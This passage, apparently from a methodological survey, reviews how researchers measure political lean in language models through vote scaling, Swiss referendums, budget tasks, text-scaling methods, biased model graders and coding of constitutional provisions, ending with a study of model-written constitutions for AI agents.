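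We can add a language model to the table as a fifth row. If it votes Yes, Yes, No, the software places it beside Cho. If it votes No, Yes, No, no position fits all three votes, but the software will assign it one anyway. The software can also make a voter who rejects everything look like a moderate. If half the proposals eased building and half restricted it, the software would place a member who always voted No somewhere in the middle.

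Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, placed models on the same ideological map as members of the US Congress. They collected the votes of 1,327 senators and representatives in 1,221 floor votes since 2007, then asked each model to vote as a member of the House on a description of each bill. On the main axis, which separates the parties, the 42 models in the comparison were to the left of the typical Republican and spread across nearly the whole gap between the two parties. One of the most liberal was Llama 3.2 1B, but its position may mean very little because it was the smallest model in the study and the only one whose answers depended heavily on the order of the options.

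The study also reports that models are more liberal than most Democrats on a second axis, usually interpreted as civil rights. But it places most of the models above the Republicans on that axis, at the end it describes as conservative, so this result is hard to interpret.

The results depended on the comparison group. Compared with a national sample of voters on 46 survey questions, every model fell on the Democratic side, and the most liberal were well to the left of the average strong Democrat. A model's average was also a poor guide to its view on a particular subject. Mistral Large was liberal on healthcare and immigration but strongly conservative on policing, so its average would mislead someone who wants a policing bill.

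Aldahoul and colleagues also compared base and tuned versions of three models on the survey questions. All but one of the base versions were near the centre, and tuning moved all three models towards the positions of strong Democrats. Ceron and colleagues, by contrast, found that most base models already had the political pattern of their training data. Noise is a less likely explanation for Aldahoul and colleagues' results than for Rozado's, because their base models mostly gave the same answers when the options changed places. But the comparison covers only three model families and US survey questions, so it can't establish how much of the lean comes from tuning.

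Tests using motions from European parliaments produced similar results. Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, had models vote on 2,701 Dutch, 10,584 Norwegian and 2,480 Spanish motions, using only the clauses that propose action, without the persuasive preambles. They then used the parties' own votes to fit a formula relating voting patterns to experts' placements of those parties, and applied it to the models' votes. In all three countries the models agreed most with left-wing parties and least with conservative and far-right parties. On social and cultural questions, however, the formula placed the models well to the traditional side of the Dutch progressives.

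Next, the researchers attributed the same motions to each party in turn. Their index is the resulting change in a model's support. If a model backs 600 of 1,000 motions with no party named and 540 when told that a certain party wrote them, the index for that party is −6%. Conservative and far-right names lowered support most consistently, especially in GPT-4o mini, which gave less support to motions attributed to right-wing parties in all three countries. The changes in other models make less political sense. Llama 2 7B became more favourable to nearly every Spanish party, and Mistral 7B became less favourable to nearly every Norwegian one.

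These models are older and mostly small, and they voted on finished proposals. The result still matters for drafting. If a name alone can change a model's vote, it might also change the clauses the model writes, and briefs often name the client, as Ted Lieu's prompt did.

### The Swiss referendums

*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) is the most direct challenge to questionnaires. Barmettler gave 66 models a questionnaire from Smartvote, a website that matches Swiss voters with candidates, and compared their answers with those of 184 members of parliament. He then asked nine leading models to vote on 48 Swiss federal referendums from 2021 to 2026, using the official voter booklets, and compared their votes with the parties' recommendations. Google's Gemini refused to vote on nearly all the referendums in the main test, which left eight models.

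The eight models agreed most with the left and least with the right on the questionnaire, but most with the centre on the referendums. Their agreement with the Social Democrats was 4 percentage points higher than with the party called The Centre on the questionnaire, but 22 points lower on the referendums. Agreement declined from left to right by a statistically significant amount for six of the eight models on the questionnaire, and for none on the referendums. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict which way it leaned in the referendums (the correlation was −0.25, and not significant).

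Two models voted No almost regardless of the proposal. xAI's Grok voted Yes on 3 of the 48 and Mistral Large on 8. Grok voted No on 91% of the proposals where Yes was the progressive choice and 94% of those where Yes was the conservative choice. For Mistral the figures were 78% and 88%. Barmettler suggests that this aversion to change might also explain some of the wider shift. Left-wing parties recommended Yes more often, so a model that becomes warier of proposals will agree with those parties less, even if its political views stay the same.

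Barmettler's contrast between an abstract questionnaire and concrete referendums is less clear-cut than he suggests. Smartvote includes proposals as specific as a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month, and the models received arguments for and against each one. In the main referendum test they received only a summary paragraph. The questionnaire and the referendums also cover different issues, and the questionnaire has four possible answers where a referendum has two. Barmettler relies on the direction of the pattern and not the size of the scores because the change of scale lowers agreement with everyone.

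The models may also have memorised the results. GPT-5.4 matched the outcome of 97.9% of the votes. Barmettler argues that memorisation cannot explain the move to the centre, but it could if the centre parties are usually on the winning side, since a model that reproduces the results would then usually agree with them. He found that models did not match outcomes significantly less often for votes held after their release, but there were few such votes.

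The models Chen and colleagues tested voted on real motions and still sided with the left, which is also evidence against a simple rule that concrete proposals make models centrist. This may be because the models were older, or because a motion asking a government to act presents less of a trade-off than a law that takes effect if it passes. A lean measured with one set of political choices did not reliably appear in another.

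The language of the question affected some models' votes far more than others'. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four national languages on 97.9% of the referendums, while Mistral did so on only half. In German, Mistral voted Yes on 17% of the referendums. In Romansh, it refused 42% of the questions and voted Yes on 82% of those it answered.

### Dividing a budget

Setting a budget is closer to drafting than voting is, because the model has to produce the content itself. In *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026) told Claude, GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Grok to act as public policy experts and divide a national social budget among 12 areas, six times each for Spain and Germany. The prompt gave the total and described the country's main problems, which for Spain included a housing crisis, youth unemployment and an ageing population.

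The models gave pensions an average of 15.3% of the social budget in Spain and 14.1% in Germany, whereas European countries spend roughly 40% to 45% of theirs on pensions. The models gave housing more than four times its real share and employment about twice its real share.

Part of this gap arises because the models had to fund education and several other areas that the list of real shares leaves out, which left less for pensions. If only the five areas on both lists are counted, the models gave pensions roughly 26% of the money in Spain, compared with about 49% in real budgets. That cuts the shortfall from nearly two-thirds to about half. The prompt may explain some of the rest, since a client who mentions a housing crisis presumably wants money spent on it. Yet GPT-4o and DeepSeek produced almost the same budget for both countries, although the two prompts described different problems.

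An orientation test would not have predicted this, because spending less on pensions and more on housing is neither clearly left nor clearly right. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán suggest that the models favour whatever people currently talk about most. The models also differed in ways a shared lean to the left cannot explain. In Spain, Claude gave pensions 25.6% and GPT-4o gave them 7.9%. The test's axes may not include the values that affect a draft most.

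### From opinion to draft

Suppose the council in the invented city learns that a model scores −4 on the economic axis and concludes that the model's draft of the Permits Act will lean left. That conclusion depends on four premises: the model's answers are stable, they reflect a disposition, the disposition operates when the model drafts, and the brief leaves room for it to affect the draft.

The general political direction of larger chat models' answers is fairly stable. When Aldahoul and colleagues reworded their survey prompt or dropped the instruction to pretend to be a voter, agreement with the original answers averaged about 0.7 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Answers to single questions are less dependable, and some models change many of them when asked in a different language. Drafting depends on single questions, so a stable average is of little use to the council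 if the model's answer on who should bear the burden of proof changes with the wording.

A disposition here means a tendency to respond to the content of political questions in a consistent direction, whatever the format. It does not require beliefs. Debevc and colleagues' larger models meet this standard, since they still leaned left after the researchers cancelled out the effects of option order, but their smallest model does not. A consistent pattern can also come from a different disposition than the one the test is meant to measure. Grok's and Mistral's referendum votes, for example, look like caution about change. If most left-wing answers on a questionnaire meant saying Yes to new policies, a model that simply favours change could be wrongly scored as socialist.

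Very little evidence supports the premise that the disposition operates during drafting. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026), which compares models' reasoning with the explanatory statements attached to Romanian bills, criticizes researchers in general for measuring bias with tests designed for people rather than with the tasks practitioners use models for. The closest available evidence is discouraging. The models Röttger and colleagues tested reversed their positions on about a third of the propositions when answering in prose, and the Swiss questionnaire did not predict the Swiss votes. Debevc and colleagues moved Gemma 3 12B from −2.73 to +6.94 on the economic axis by assigning it a free-market role, but political roles only modestly changed how models classified hate speech.

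None of this disproves the premise. With only eight models, the Swiss correlation of −0.25 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.8 to +0.6, and the models' questionnaire scores were so similar that there was little variation to predict from. Classifying hate speech is also a very different task from writing a statute. A proper test would give a range of models both a questionnaire and a set of drafting briefs, then check whether the models that score further left also produce more left-leaning drafts.

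The last premise, that the brief leaves the model room to choose, is the easiest to defend for short briefs. The Permits Act brief allows at least 64 different Acts, and the models' budgets differed widely when the prompt fixed little beyond the total. A longer brief leaves less room, and so may an instruction about whose side to take. Santurkar and colleagues found that telling an early model to answer as a member of a group brought it somewhat closer to that group's opinions but did not remove the mismatch. Gemma's jump of nearly ten points suggests that some newer models will shift much further toward the client's side.

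Even if all four premises held, the council could not tell from a score of −4 whether its Act will favour builders or neighbours, because that divide only partly matches the left–right divide.

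## Ideology in wording: scaling the text of a draft

A model's answers may not reflect the slant of its drafts, so researchers may do better to examine the drafts themselves. *Text scaling* estimates a text's position on an ideological scale from its words or meaning. Political scientists developed it for party manifestos and speeches, to avoid coding every sentence by hand. Older methods count words, and newer ones use a language model to score the text.

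### Wordscores: comparing a draft with known texts

*Extracting Policy Positions from Political Texts Using Words as Data* (Laver, Benoit and Garry, 2003) introduced Wordscores, a method that starts from reference texts whose positions the researcher knows or is willing to assume. A computer works out which words are typical of each position and uses them to place new texts, without using the words' meanings.

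Let F(*w*, *r*) be the share of reference text *r* that consists of the word *w*, and let K(*r*) be that text's known position. Then

P(*w*, *r*) = F(*w*, *r*) / (sum of F(*w*, *r*) over all reference texts)

S(*w*) = sum over *r* of P(*w*, *r*) × K(*r*)

S(draft) = sum over *w* of F(*w*, draft) × S(*w*)

P(*w*, *r*) is the probability that someone who sees the word *w* is reading text *r* rather than one of the others. S(*w*) is the word's score, and the draft's score is the average score of its words.

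Suppose a researcher has two old housing laws, one written for tenants (position −1) and one for property owners (+1). "Tenants" has a frequency of 0.03 in the tenants' law and 0.01 in the owners' law, so the probabilities are 0.75 for the tenants' law and 0.25 for the owners' law, and the word's score is 0.75 × (−1) + 0.25 × (+1) = −0.5. The researcher can then score a ten-word excerpt from a new draft as follows.

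| Word | Frequency in the −1 text | Frequency in the +1 text | Word score | Uses in the draft | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tenants | 0.03 | 0.01 | −0.5 | 2 | −1.0 |
| owners | 0.01 | 0.03 | +0.5 | 1 | +0.5 |
| board | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 | 7 | 0 |

Dividing the total of −0.5 by ten words gives a score of −0.05. The draft mentions tenants twice as often as owners, but its score is almost exactly in the centre because most of its words are "board". Without "board", the score would be −0.17. A real statute consists mostly of words like "application", "section" and "within", which both sides use equally. If only three words in a hundred distinguish the sides, the same two-to-one ratio gives −0.005.

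Shared words bunch the scores together, so Laver and colleagues rescaled the new texts' scores. They multiplied each new text's distance from the average by the ratio of the reference texts' spread to the new texts' spread. This worked for manifestos, whose authors really do disagree. Using the 1992 manifestos of three British parties as references, they placed the same parties' 1997 manifestos and closely reproduced published estimates.

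Stretching the scores can mislead when the texts are drafts. Suppose three nearly identical Acts score −0.05, 0 and +0.05, while the reference texts, two laws written for opposite sides, score −1 and +1. The standard deviation is 0.05 for the Acts and 1.41 for the reference texts, so stretching multiplies the distances between the Acts by about 28. The outer two Acts then score −1.41 and +1.41, which puts them further apart than the reference texts. Laver and colleagues recommend always reporting the raw scores as well.

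They also supply a formula for the standard error, which is 0.085 for the ten-word scrap, so its score of −0.05 is indistinguishable from zero. In a thousand words with the same proportions, the standard error would fall to 0.0085, and the same score would look like a definite lean. But the formula treats every word as a separate piece of evidence, so if a drafter copies one clause that mentions tenants six times, that single choice is counted as six.

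### Wordfish: no reference texts

Wordfish, which Slapin and Proksch (2008), in *A Scaling Model for Estimating Time-Series Party Positions from Texts*, tried out on German parties, needs no reference texts. It assumes that documents differ mainly along one line and looks for the line that best explains their word counts. In the notation of Riesch (2025), in *Wordkrill*, the expected number of times λ that word *j* appears in document *i* is

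log λᵢⱼ = αᵢ + ψⱼ + βⱼθᵢ

Here α accounts for the document's length and ψ for how common the word is. θ is the document's position, and β measures how strongly the word's frequency changes with position. If a word has a β of −0.7 and appears 10 times in a draft at the centre (θ = 0), the formula predicts about 20 uses in a draft at −1 and 5 in a draft at +1.

The computer finds these numbers much as ideal-point software does, fitting the documents and the words in turn. In each round it rescales the positions to an average of 0 and a variance of 1. If every draft in a set favours builders, their average position is still 0, so Wordfish cannot detect a slant they all share. To measure a shared slant, the researcher has to include a baseline text in the set and measure distances from it.

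The researcher also doesn't choose what the line means. Riesch warns that it may reflect topic or style instead of political position. When *How to Avoid Pitfalls in Statistical Analysis of Political Texts* scaled whole German manifestos from 1969 to 2005, changes in the political agenda dominated the estimates. *Semantic Scaling* (Burnham, 2023) gives the example of "y'all", which could look like a sign of hostility to Joe Biden only because people in the American South say it more. Suppose a researcher runs Wordfish on ten Permits Acts by a model and ten by lawyers. If the lawyers write "shall" where the model writes "must", the two groups may end up at opposite ends of the line, and the researcher could mistake the gap for leakage.

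For speeches, Lauderdale and Herzog (2014) reduce the effect of topic by scaling each debate separately and then combining the results. Similarly, one can compare only drafts written from the same brief, though this does not remove differences in style. Riesch's extension adds further β and θ terms so that documents can differ along several dimensions. It keeps these dimensions uncorrelated, which would distort the results if drafters who favour building also tend to favour tenants.

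### Asking a language model

In *Positioning Political Texts with Large Language Models by Asking and Averaging*, Le Mens and Gallego (2023) give a model a manifesto one sentence at a time and ask where each sentence stands on economic policy, from 0 (extremely left) to 100 (extremely right). The model should answer "NA" if the sentence has nothing to do with economic policy. The manifesto's position is the average of the numerical answers.

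The best models' results correlated above 0.90 with positions based on expert coding, crowd workers' ratings or votes. The tests covered 18 British manifestos, US senators' tweets, and speeches to the European Parliament in ten languages. Scoring 900 tweets cost $1.50 with GPT-4 and £1,626 with human raters. Scoring a manifesto sentence by sentence worked better than giving the model the whole text at once.

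Leaving out sentences scored "NA" stops neutral vocabulary from pulling the average towards the centre, provided the model uses "NA" when it should. Suppose a model scores a Permits Act of 40 sentences, giving three sentences 30, one 70 and the rest "NA". The average is 160/4 = 40. If the model gives the 36 procedural sentences a 50 instead, the average becomes 49. Gara (2026), in *The Model as One Rater Among Several*, makes the same point about political parties, arguing that recording a party with no part in a dispute as standing in the middle of it drags every average towards the centre. A model might also well answer "NA" to one of the most important sentences in the Act, "An application not decided within 90 days counts as approved", because it contains no political language.

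A prompt in *Valid Inference with Imperfect Synthetic Data* (2025) gives a model the text of a congressional bill and instructs it to place the bill on the DW-NOMINATE scale. Political scientists derive this scale from votes in Congress, and it runs from about −1 (most liberal) to +1 (most conservative). The prompt does not allow a score of zero, so the model must place even a bill that names a post office on the liberal or conservative side.

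Burnham has the model decide only whether each text implies statements written by the researcher, such as "The author of this text supports Republicans". A formula like the one for ideal points then places each author by how often their texts imply each statement. This limits how regional dialect or drafting style can affect the result. Burnham's policy scores for members of Congress matched those derived from their votes. Using statements such as "An undecided application counts as approved" would amount to scoring a draft by its provisions. Däubler and Benoit moved in that direction by running a variant of Wordfish on hand-coded policy categories instead of words.

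Gara proposes treating each model like one expert in an expert survey, whose judgment is fallible and most useful when combined with others'. Nine models from eight laboratories placed 80 parties from the Middle East and North Africa on scales from −10 to +10. Gara publishes the median score, which a single serious misreading cannot move far, or a range where the scores diverge sharply. Giving two of the models written definitions of the scales also helped, moving their scores by 1.8 points on average and narrowing the gap between them from 2.81 to 2.50.

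The models still disagreed on some questions despite the definitions. On whether Hayat Tahrir al-Sham supports the "regime" in Syria, five models answered −9 or −10 and four answered between +7 and +8. They agreed on the facts, but some took "regime" to mean the government the group had overthrown and others the one it now runs. A scale for "favours property owners" would have the same flaw in the invented city, where one owner wants to build and the owner next door wants to stop it, and averaging the scores would hide the disagreement.

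### What Rozado found in policy advice

Rozado's *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* used word counts and a language model to score text written by other models. The study covered 20 chat models, six base models and two models tuned on politically skewed data, Leftwing GPT and Rightwing GPT. Each wrote 30 policy recommendations for the United States on each of 27 topics, such as housing, energy and immigration, along with comments on 290 public figures. A typical prompt was a request for ways the country could refine its policies on a topic. Writing recommendations is closer to drafting than answering a questionnaire is, but the models produced advice rather than rules.

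For the word count, Rozado picked the 1,000 two-word phrases most typical of each party in the Congressional Record from 2010 to 2022. Democrats were much more likely to say "gun violence" and "minimum wage", and Republicans to say "balanced budget" and "southern border". He used *New York Times* articles to identify and discard phrases that rarely appear outside Congress.

He then used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare each model's use of the phrases with each party's. This measures how far two sets of frequencies are from their average, and it is 0 when they are identical. A model's score is its divergence from the Democrats minus its divergence from the Republicans, so a negative score means that its wording is closer to the Democrats' than to the Republicans'. For example, if there were only two phrases, and Democrats used them in the ratio 80 to 20, Republicans 20 to 80 and a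 model 60 to 40, the divergences would be 0.035 and 0.125, and the score would be −0.09.

Every chat model wrote more like the Democrats. The base models leaned the same way, but much less. To validate the measure, Rozado applied it to a million articles from 48 news outlets. The results had a correlation of 0.80 with ratings of the outlets' bias by the company AllSides.

That is good evidence that the measure puts texts in roughly the right order. It doesn't show that zero is the political centre, because adding the same amount to every outlet's score would leave the correlation unchanged. The results for the two deliberately tuned models are a reason to worry about this. Leftwing GPT used far more Democratic phrases than Republican ones, while Rightwing GPT used only slightly more Republican ones. Rozado suggests that Leftwing GPT may be more extreme, but also that Democrats' favourite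 phrases may be more common in everyday English. If they are, ordinary prose would score as Democratic, and part of the chat models' lean would come from the measure itself. He could not settle this because there is no agreed sample of everyday language to compare with.

Rozado also used GPT-4o mini as a *grader model*, a language model that scores the output of another model, to label each policy recommendation as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning. It labelled most of every chat model's recommendations as left-leaning. It also placed Leftwing GPT and Rightwing GPT on the sides they were tuned for, so it could detect right-wing advice. However, two models at the extremes are an easy test, which shows little about where the grader draws the line between centrist and left-leaning. The grader also scored chat models' writing about public figures on the left as warmer than their writing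 about those on the right.

Rozado combined these results with the orientation tests into one ranking. Among the chat models, Google's small Gemma 1.1 2B ranked as the least slanted and its Gemini 1.5 Flash as the most. He notes that a different mix of methods might have produced a different order. Developers have since replaced all of these chat models with newer ones, so the ranking is only of historical interest.

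### Why statutes resist scaling

Rozado's texts argue for policies in ordinary prose, which leaves plenty of room for phrases that reveal ideology. A statute leaves much less, because it uses standard vocabulary and often contains clauses copied from older laws. If the model and the lawyers copy the same definitions into the Permits Act, the copied text cancels out when a researcher compares the two drafts, but if only the lawyers copy them, the difference in wording may look like slant.

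Suitable reference texts are also hard to find. Laver and colleagues advise that reference texts should use the same vocabulary in the same context as the texts to be scored, and they warn against using manifestos to score speeches. Speeches are similarly unsuitable for scoring statutes. US immigration law, for instance, uses the term "alien", so a bill amending that law is likely to use the term regardless of its sponsor, while in a speech the word would suggest a speaker on the right.

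Existing statutes would have the right vocabulary, but a researcher would need to know their ideological positions, and many are compromises between parties. Dee and Garlick (2025), in *Measuring the Policy Content of Congressional and American State Legislation*, used machine learning to label 1.687 million legislative documents from Congress and the 50 states by policy topic. A researcher could use their data to find other housing bills, but not to determine which side those bills take.

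A single left-right scale also suits the Permits Act badly. An Act meant to produce cheap rental housing might mention tenants so often that Wordscores places it on the left, even if all five contested clauses favour builders.

Word counts also miss the differences that matter most in a rule. "The applicant must prove the objector wrong" and "the objector must prove the applicant wrong" put the burden of proof on opposite parties but contain the same words, so Wordscores and Wordfish cannot tell them apart. Changing "approved" to "refused" in the deadline clause alters only one word. In a 3,000-word Act, with reference texts at −1 and +1, that can move the Wordscores result by at most 2/3,000, or about 0.0007. A language model can read both burden-of-proof sentences correctly, but some of a rule's effects do not show in its wording.

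### When the grader shares the slant

A grader model is usually trained on much the same kind of text as the model that wrote the draft. If the draft favours builders and the grader's midpoint is shifted equally far in their favour, the grader will rate the draft as neutral.

Suppose a grader's score for a draft is T + s + e, where T is the true score, s is a shift that all graders share and e is the grader's own error. Averaging the scores of nine graders with independent errors cuts the typical error from e to a third, but leaves s unchanged. The nine models on Gara's panel reached 0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, but Gara stresses that models trained on overlapping data could agree that closely and all be wrong. The panel's models had mostly scored parties from memory. When one of them scored from cited documents instead, its answers moved by 3.7 points on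 average, more than the typical gap of about two points between different models.

The shift distorts estimates of leakage less. If the same grader scores the model's drafts and the lawyers' drafts, the shift cancels out of the difference, (T₁ + s) − (T₂ + s) = T₁ − T₂. It cancels only if the grader applies the same shift to both sets, and several experiments give reason to doubt that.

*Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 2024) had four models label 200 statements on immigration from Austrian party manifestos as positive, neutral or negative. Each model labelled every statement without a party name and again with each of four party names inserted. Naming the Greens raised the probability of a "positive" label by 13.9 percentage points, while naming the far-right Freedom Party lowered it by 15.9 points.

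Human coders had shown the same tendency in an earlier experiment, but only for the Greens and the Freedom Party, whereas the models also reacted to the two centrist parties. When Vallejo Vera and Driggers analysed both experiments in the same way, the Greens' name raised "positive" labels by 22 points among humans and 46 among models. Some of this effect may be sensible inference, since a vague promise of "modern" immigration policy probably means different things from different parties. It is still a problem for grading drafts, because a grader that sees the client's name may score the client's reputation instead of the clauses.

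*Whose Side Are You On?* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and Chhabra, 2025) shows why researchers might want to leave the names in. GPT-4o's accuracy in classifying liberal political news videos rose from 54% to 70% when it was told which channel had published them. Its label for one headline about Donald Trump's prospects changed from neutral to liberal when it was told that the headline came from CNN. Knowing the source improves accuracy when most of the source's output fits its reputation, but reduces it when a draft departs from what people expect of its sponsor.

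Graders may also treat their own output differently. Most work on this concerns the quality of answers rather than their politics. *UDA* (2025) reports that on one set of questions, models' ratings of their own answers ranged from 38% below to 90% above other judges' ratings. Because a high self-rating may be deserved, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracts a trusted reference judgement from the model's self-rating, and *Play Favorites* (2025) compares self-ratings with an independent judge's ratings while allowing for some judges being stricter overall.

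In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models rated sets of story constraints that models had picked from a shared list, which removed any recognisable writing style. The models did not favour their own sets when they did not know whose they were. When the sets were labelled, the models raised scores for those marked as their own and lowered scores for those marked as another's, whether or not the labels were true. Hiding the author's name is therefore worthwhile, but it may not be enough for a draft law, since a grader could recognise its own style in several pages of prose.

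*Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of how models treat countries in international conflicts, used Claude Opus 4.5 as its main grader and, as a precaution, tested no other model from Anthropic. The researchers also had a grader from a different developer rescore everything, hid the countries' names, and compared the main grader with human annotators. The two graders ranked the models consistently, hiding the names changed little, and the main grader agreed reasonably well with the annotators. The small effect of names contrasts with the Austrian result, so researchers have to test for it in each study.

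Checking a grader against human ratings has limits as well. People react to party names too, and a grader that agrees with them about manifestos may disagree with them about statutes. Le Mens and Gallego found high correlations but still advise validating their method in each new domain before using it there.

### Drafts of known slant

Rozado used Leftwing GPT and Rightwing GPT as controls because he knew in advance which way they should lean. Controls for the Permits Act could be much finer-grained. Lawyers could write six versions that settle 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 of the contested clauses in favour of builders, and a researcher could mix them with the drafts the grader has to score.

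Suppose the grader, asked for a score from 0 to 5, gives these versions 1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 2.5, 3.0 and 3.5. It puts them in the right order but squeezes them together, following the rule

grade = 1.0 + 0.5 × true score.

If the grader then gives the model's draft a 3.0, the true score is (3.0 − 1.0)/0.5 = 4. The median resident's score is 2, so the slant is +2.0. A researcher who used the grade without correcting it would have reported +1.0.

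The correction assumes that the grader scores the model's drafts the same way it scores the lawyers'. To check this, the researcher can have the model write a second set of controls from briefs that specify all five clauses, which fixes the content but leaves the style to the model. If the grader scores these differently from the lawyers' versions with the same clauses, it is reacting to style. The researcher can also keep the clauses and replace a preamble that praises new homes with one that praises quiet streets. If the scores change with the preamble, the grader is measuring tone, and its score for the model's draft would be weak evidence of who wins before the board.

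## Ideology in content: coding the provisions of a constitution

The preamble of the Permits Act does not affect a count of how many contested clauses favour builders. Researchers can treat a constitution the same way. They list the provisions it might contain, record whether each one is in the text, and look for a pattern in the results. The drafter's choice between "shall" and "must" does not change the coding, and the burden-of-proof sentences that a word count cannot tell apart would be coded differently.

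### Sixty yes-or-no questions

Law and Versteeg (2011) used this approach in *The Evolution and Ideology of Global Constitutionalism* to rank the world's constitutions by ideology. They coded all 729 constitutions that were in force in 188 countries at any time from 1946 to 2006, and condensed the data into an index of 60 yes-or-no items. Half are civil and political rights, such as freedom of religion. The rest include social rights such as education, rights for groups such as children and minorities, and a few policies and institutions, such as an official religion or courts that can strike down laws.

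A provision has to be fairly explicit to count as a Yes, so a right to "liberty" does not count as a ban on arbitrary arrest, even in a country whose courts read it that way. The United Kingdom's Human Rights Act counts as a Yes for the rights in the European Convention on Human Rights because it prints them in full. The constitution of the Republic of Congo declares human rights treaties part of itself without listing their contents, so it does not count as a Yes for the rights they contain.

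The list divides some subjects much more finely than others. Nine items concern courts and trials, including separate items for a public trial, a timely trial and a lawyer, while food, water, housing, health and social security share a single item. A drafter can therefore change three answers by adding three rights for defendants, but at most one by adding three welfare rights. This is the same weighting problem as in the Permits Act, and splitting the welfare item into five might produce a different map.

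Law and Versteeg turned the answers into positions by treating each included provision as a Yes vote and applying a method related to those that place legislators. Their software arranges the constitutions on a map and draws a cutting line for each provision, leaving as few constitutions as possible on the wrong side. Each constitution counts once for every year it is in force, which gives 8,155 entries. Of these, 6,667 include a right of assembly, so someone who guessed Yes every time would make 1,488 mistakes. The best cutting line makes 532 mistakes, a proportional reduction of 1 − 532/1,488 = 0.64.

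Over all 60 items, a map with two axes gets 89.6% of the answers right, which Law and Versteeg describe as explaining 90% of the variation. That overstates the map's fit, because guessing the more common answer for every provision would already be right about 74% of the time, as implied by the map's overall reduction in error of 0.60. Removing three-fifths of the mistakes made by guessing is still a good result. Two-axis maps of votes in the US Congress remove about half, though with slightly different software.

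### Libertarian and statist constitutions

The software does not label the axes, so Law and Versteeg had to interpret them. One axis measures little more than how many rights a constitution contains (the correlation is 0.94), and they call it comprehensiveness. They interpreted the other by looking at which provisions distinguish equally comprehensive constitutions. Bans on torture and arbitrary arrest, the presumption of innocence, the right to a lawyer and judicial review are more common towards the end they call libertarian. Most of these protect individuals from the state, often through the courts. Rights to work, education and social security, along with duties for citizens, are more common towards the end they call statist, and these presuppose a state that does more. In 2006 the United States scored −0.43 and the United Kingdom −0.22, while Germany scored 0.50, China 0.60 and North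 Korea 0.68.

Between 1946 and 2006, constitutions came to have more rights in common. The average constitution went from containing 19 of the index's 56 substantive rights to containing 33, and by 2006 about 97% protected religion, expression, property and equality. The average ideology score also moved towards the libertarian end, but the share of constitutions with scores near zero fell from over 40% to 20%. Law and Versteeg conclude that constitutions are dividing into a larger libertarian family and a smaller statist one, and that constitutions within each family are becoming more alike while the two families move apart.

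The statist family forms a clear, tight group around 0.5. The libertarian family is less distinct. In one plot it lies between 0 and −0.3, while another shows separate peaks near −0.5 and −1, the first of which shrank between 1986 and 2006. The positions are also approximate, because the method places each constitution only within a small region of the map. On 242 occasions a score changed although the text had not. A different scaling method gave similar positions (correlation 0.89), so the gap between Germany and the United States is probably real, but a gap of 0.05 between two drafts would mean little.

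### What the axis means

A libertarian score may reflect a constitution's ancestry more than anyone's convictions. The ideology score correlates at −0.59 with having an English-derived, common-law legal system, but at only −0.28 with democracy. Britain gave many of its colonies ready-made bills of rights at independence. Ramdas, Huang and colleagues find in *The Genesis of Constitutions* that the influence of the US Constitution of 1789 and the French one of 1848 never fully disappeared. A model might likewise produce libertarian drafts because it imitates English-language constitutions, even if it has no general tendency to favour limited government. The drafts would still have a slant, but giving the model other precedents might be enough to correct it.

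Welfare rights are at the statist end of the axis, but so are duties for citizens, which a conservative might like, so the axis does not run from left to right. A constitution's position on the map barely predicts whether it includes the right to bear arms or restrictions on abortion, two of the provisions that most divide American voters. For the right to bear arms, the best cutting line makes only 1% fewer mistakes than assuming that no constitution includes that right.

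One axis may also be too few. Law (2016), in *Constitutional Archetypes*, used software to analyse the vocabulary of preambles and found three recurring types. Liberal preambles present the state as a danger to restrain, while statist ones present it as embodying a community and pursuing its goals. Universalist preambles, now the most common type, appeal to international law and human rights. Iran has one of the most statist preambles in the world, yet its provisions scored 0.00 in 2006. Measuring only the preamble, or only the rights, would have given a very different impression of the document.

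The index covers mainly rights and leaves out most of a constitution's rules about power. It has items for the right to vote, political parties and judicial review, but none for how long a president serves, who appoints the judges or how hard the text is to amend. Luxembourg's constitution scored 0.53, not far from North Korea's, because both promise work, rest for workers, free schooling and private property. Law and Versteeg suggest that welfare democracies and authoritarian regimes may need separate groups. They also found that, among countries with similar levels of democracy and constitutions of similar age, those that respected rights less in practice promised more of them.

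The index also leaves out general clauses that limit rights, except for limits on property, so "freedom of expression" and "freedom of expression within the limits of the law" both count as Yes. The Comparative Constitutions Project codes more broadly. Its readers fill in a survey about each constitution, according to Life & Letters (2023), a University of Texas magazine. Using the project's data, the political scientist Zachary Elkins and his colleagues found that constitutions with a flexible amendment procedure tend to last longer.

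### Forty constitutions for a community of AI agents

In October 2026 Ricaud and Galushko published the closest thing yet to a study of this kind on model-written drafts. Their brief describes a virtual world of AI agents and asks models for a bill of rights, the agents' obligations to each other, and "red lines" that nobody may cross. It requires negative rights, positive rights and protections for vulnerable groups. The polity is fictional, and no court has ever had to apply a right of the kind the models were writing.

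They ran 40 sessions with six model families: DeepSeek, Gemini, Mistral, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS, Z-AI's GLM and Elephant Alpha, whose developer is undisclosed. In each session, a single model played every role in a constitutional assembly, which had a neutral secretary and five debaters. Four debaters argued from an idealist, pragmatic, libertarian or communitarian outlook, and the fifth was a "Digital Rights Expert". Half the sessions added an authoritarian "Hegemon" to oppose the others, and in half, humans could enter the virtual world. Each debater proposed a few articles, the secretary pooled them without names, and after two rounds of argument the secretary wrote the constitution. The debaters then voted on each clause, but the votes did not change the text that the researchers analysed.

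The 40 constitutions contain 627 clauses. Ricaud and Galushko drew their categories from the clauses rather than from a fixed list, because human constitutions have no provisions on copying or rewinding a citizen. Claude models that took no part in the debates helped them sort the clauses into 11 themes and 50 subcategories. This method can find provisions nobody thought to list, but it can't detect missing ones, so they had to look for gaps separately.

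All six families agreed on a core set of provisions. Every constitution bans "digital slavery", and nearly all protect agents from arbitrary termination. The core also includes a guaranteed minimum of computing power, due process and a ban on deceptive design. Some of this agreement comes from the brief, which required protections for vulnerable groups but did not mention slavery or computing power.

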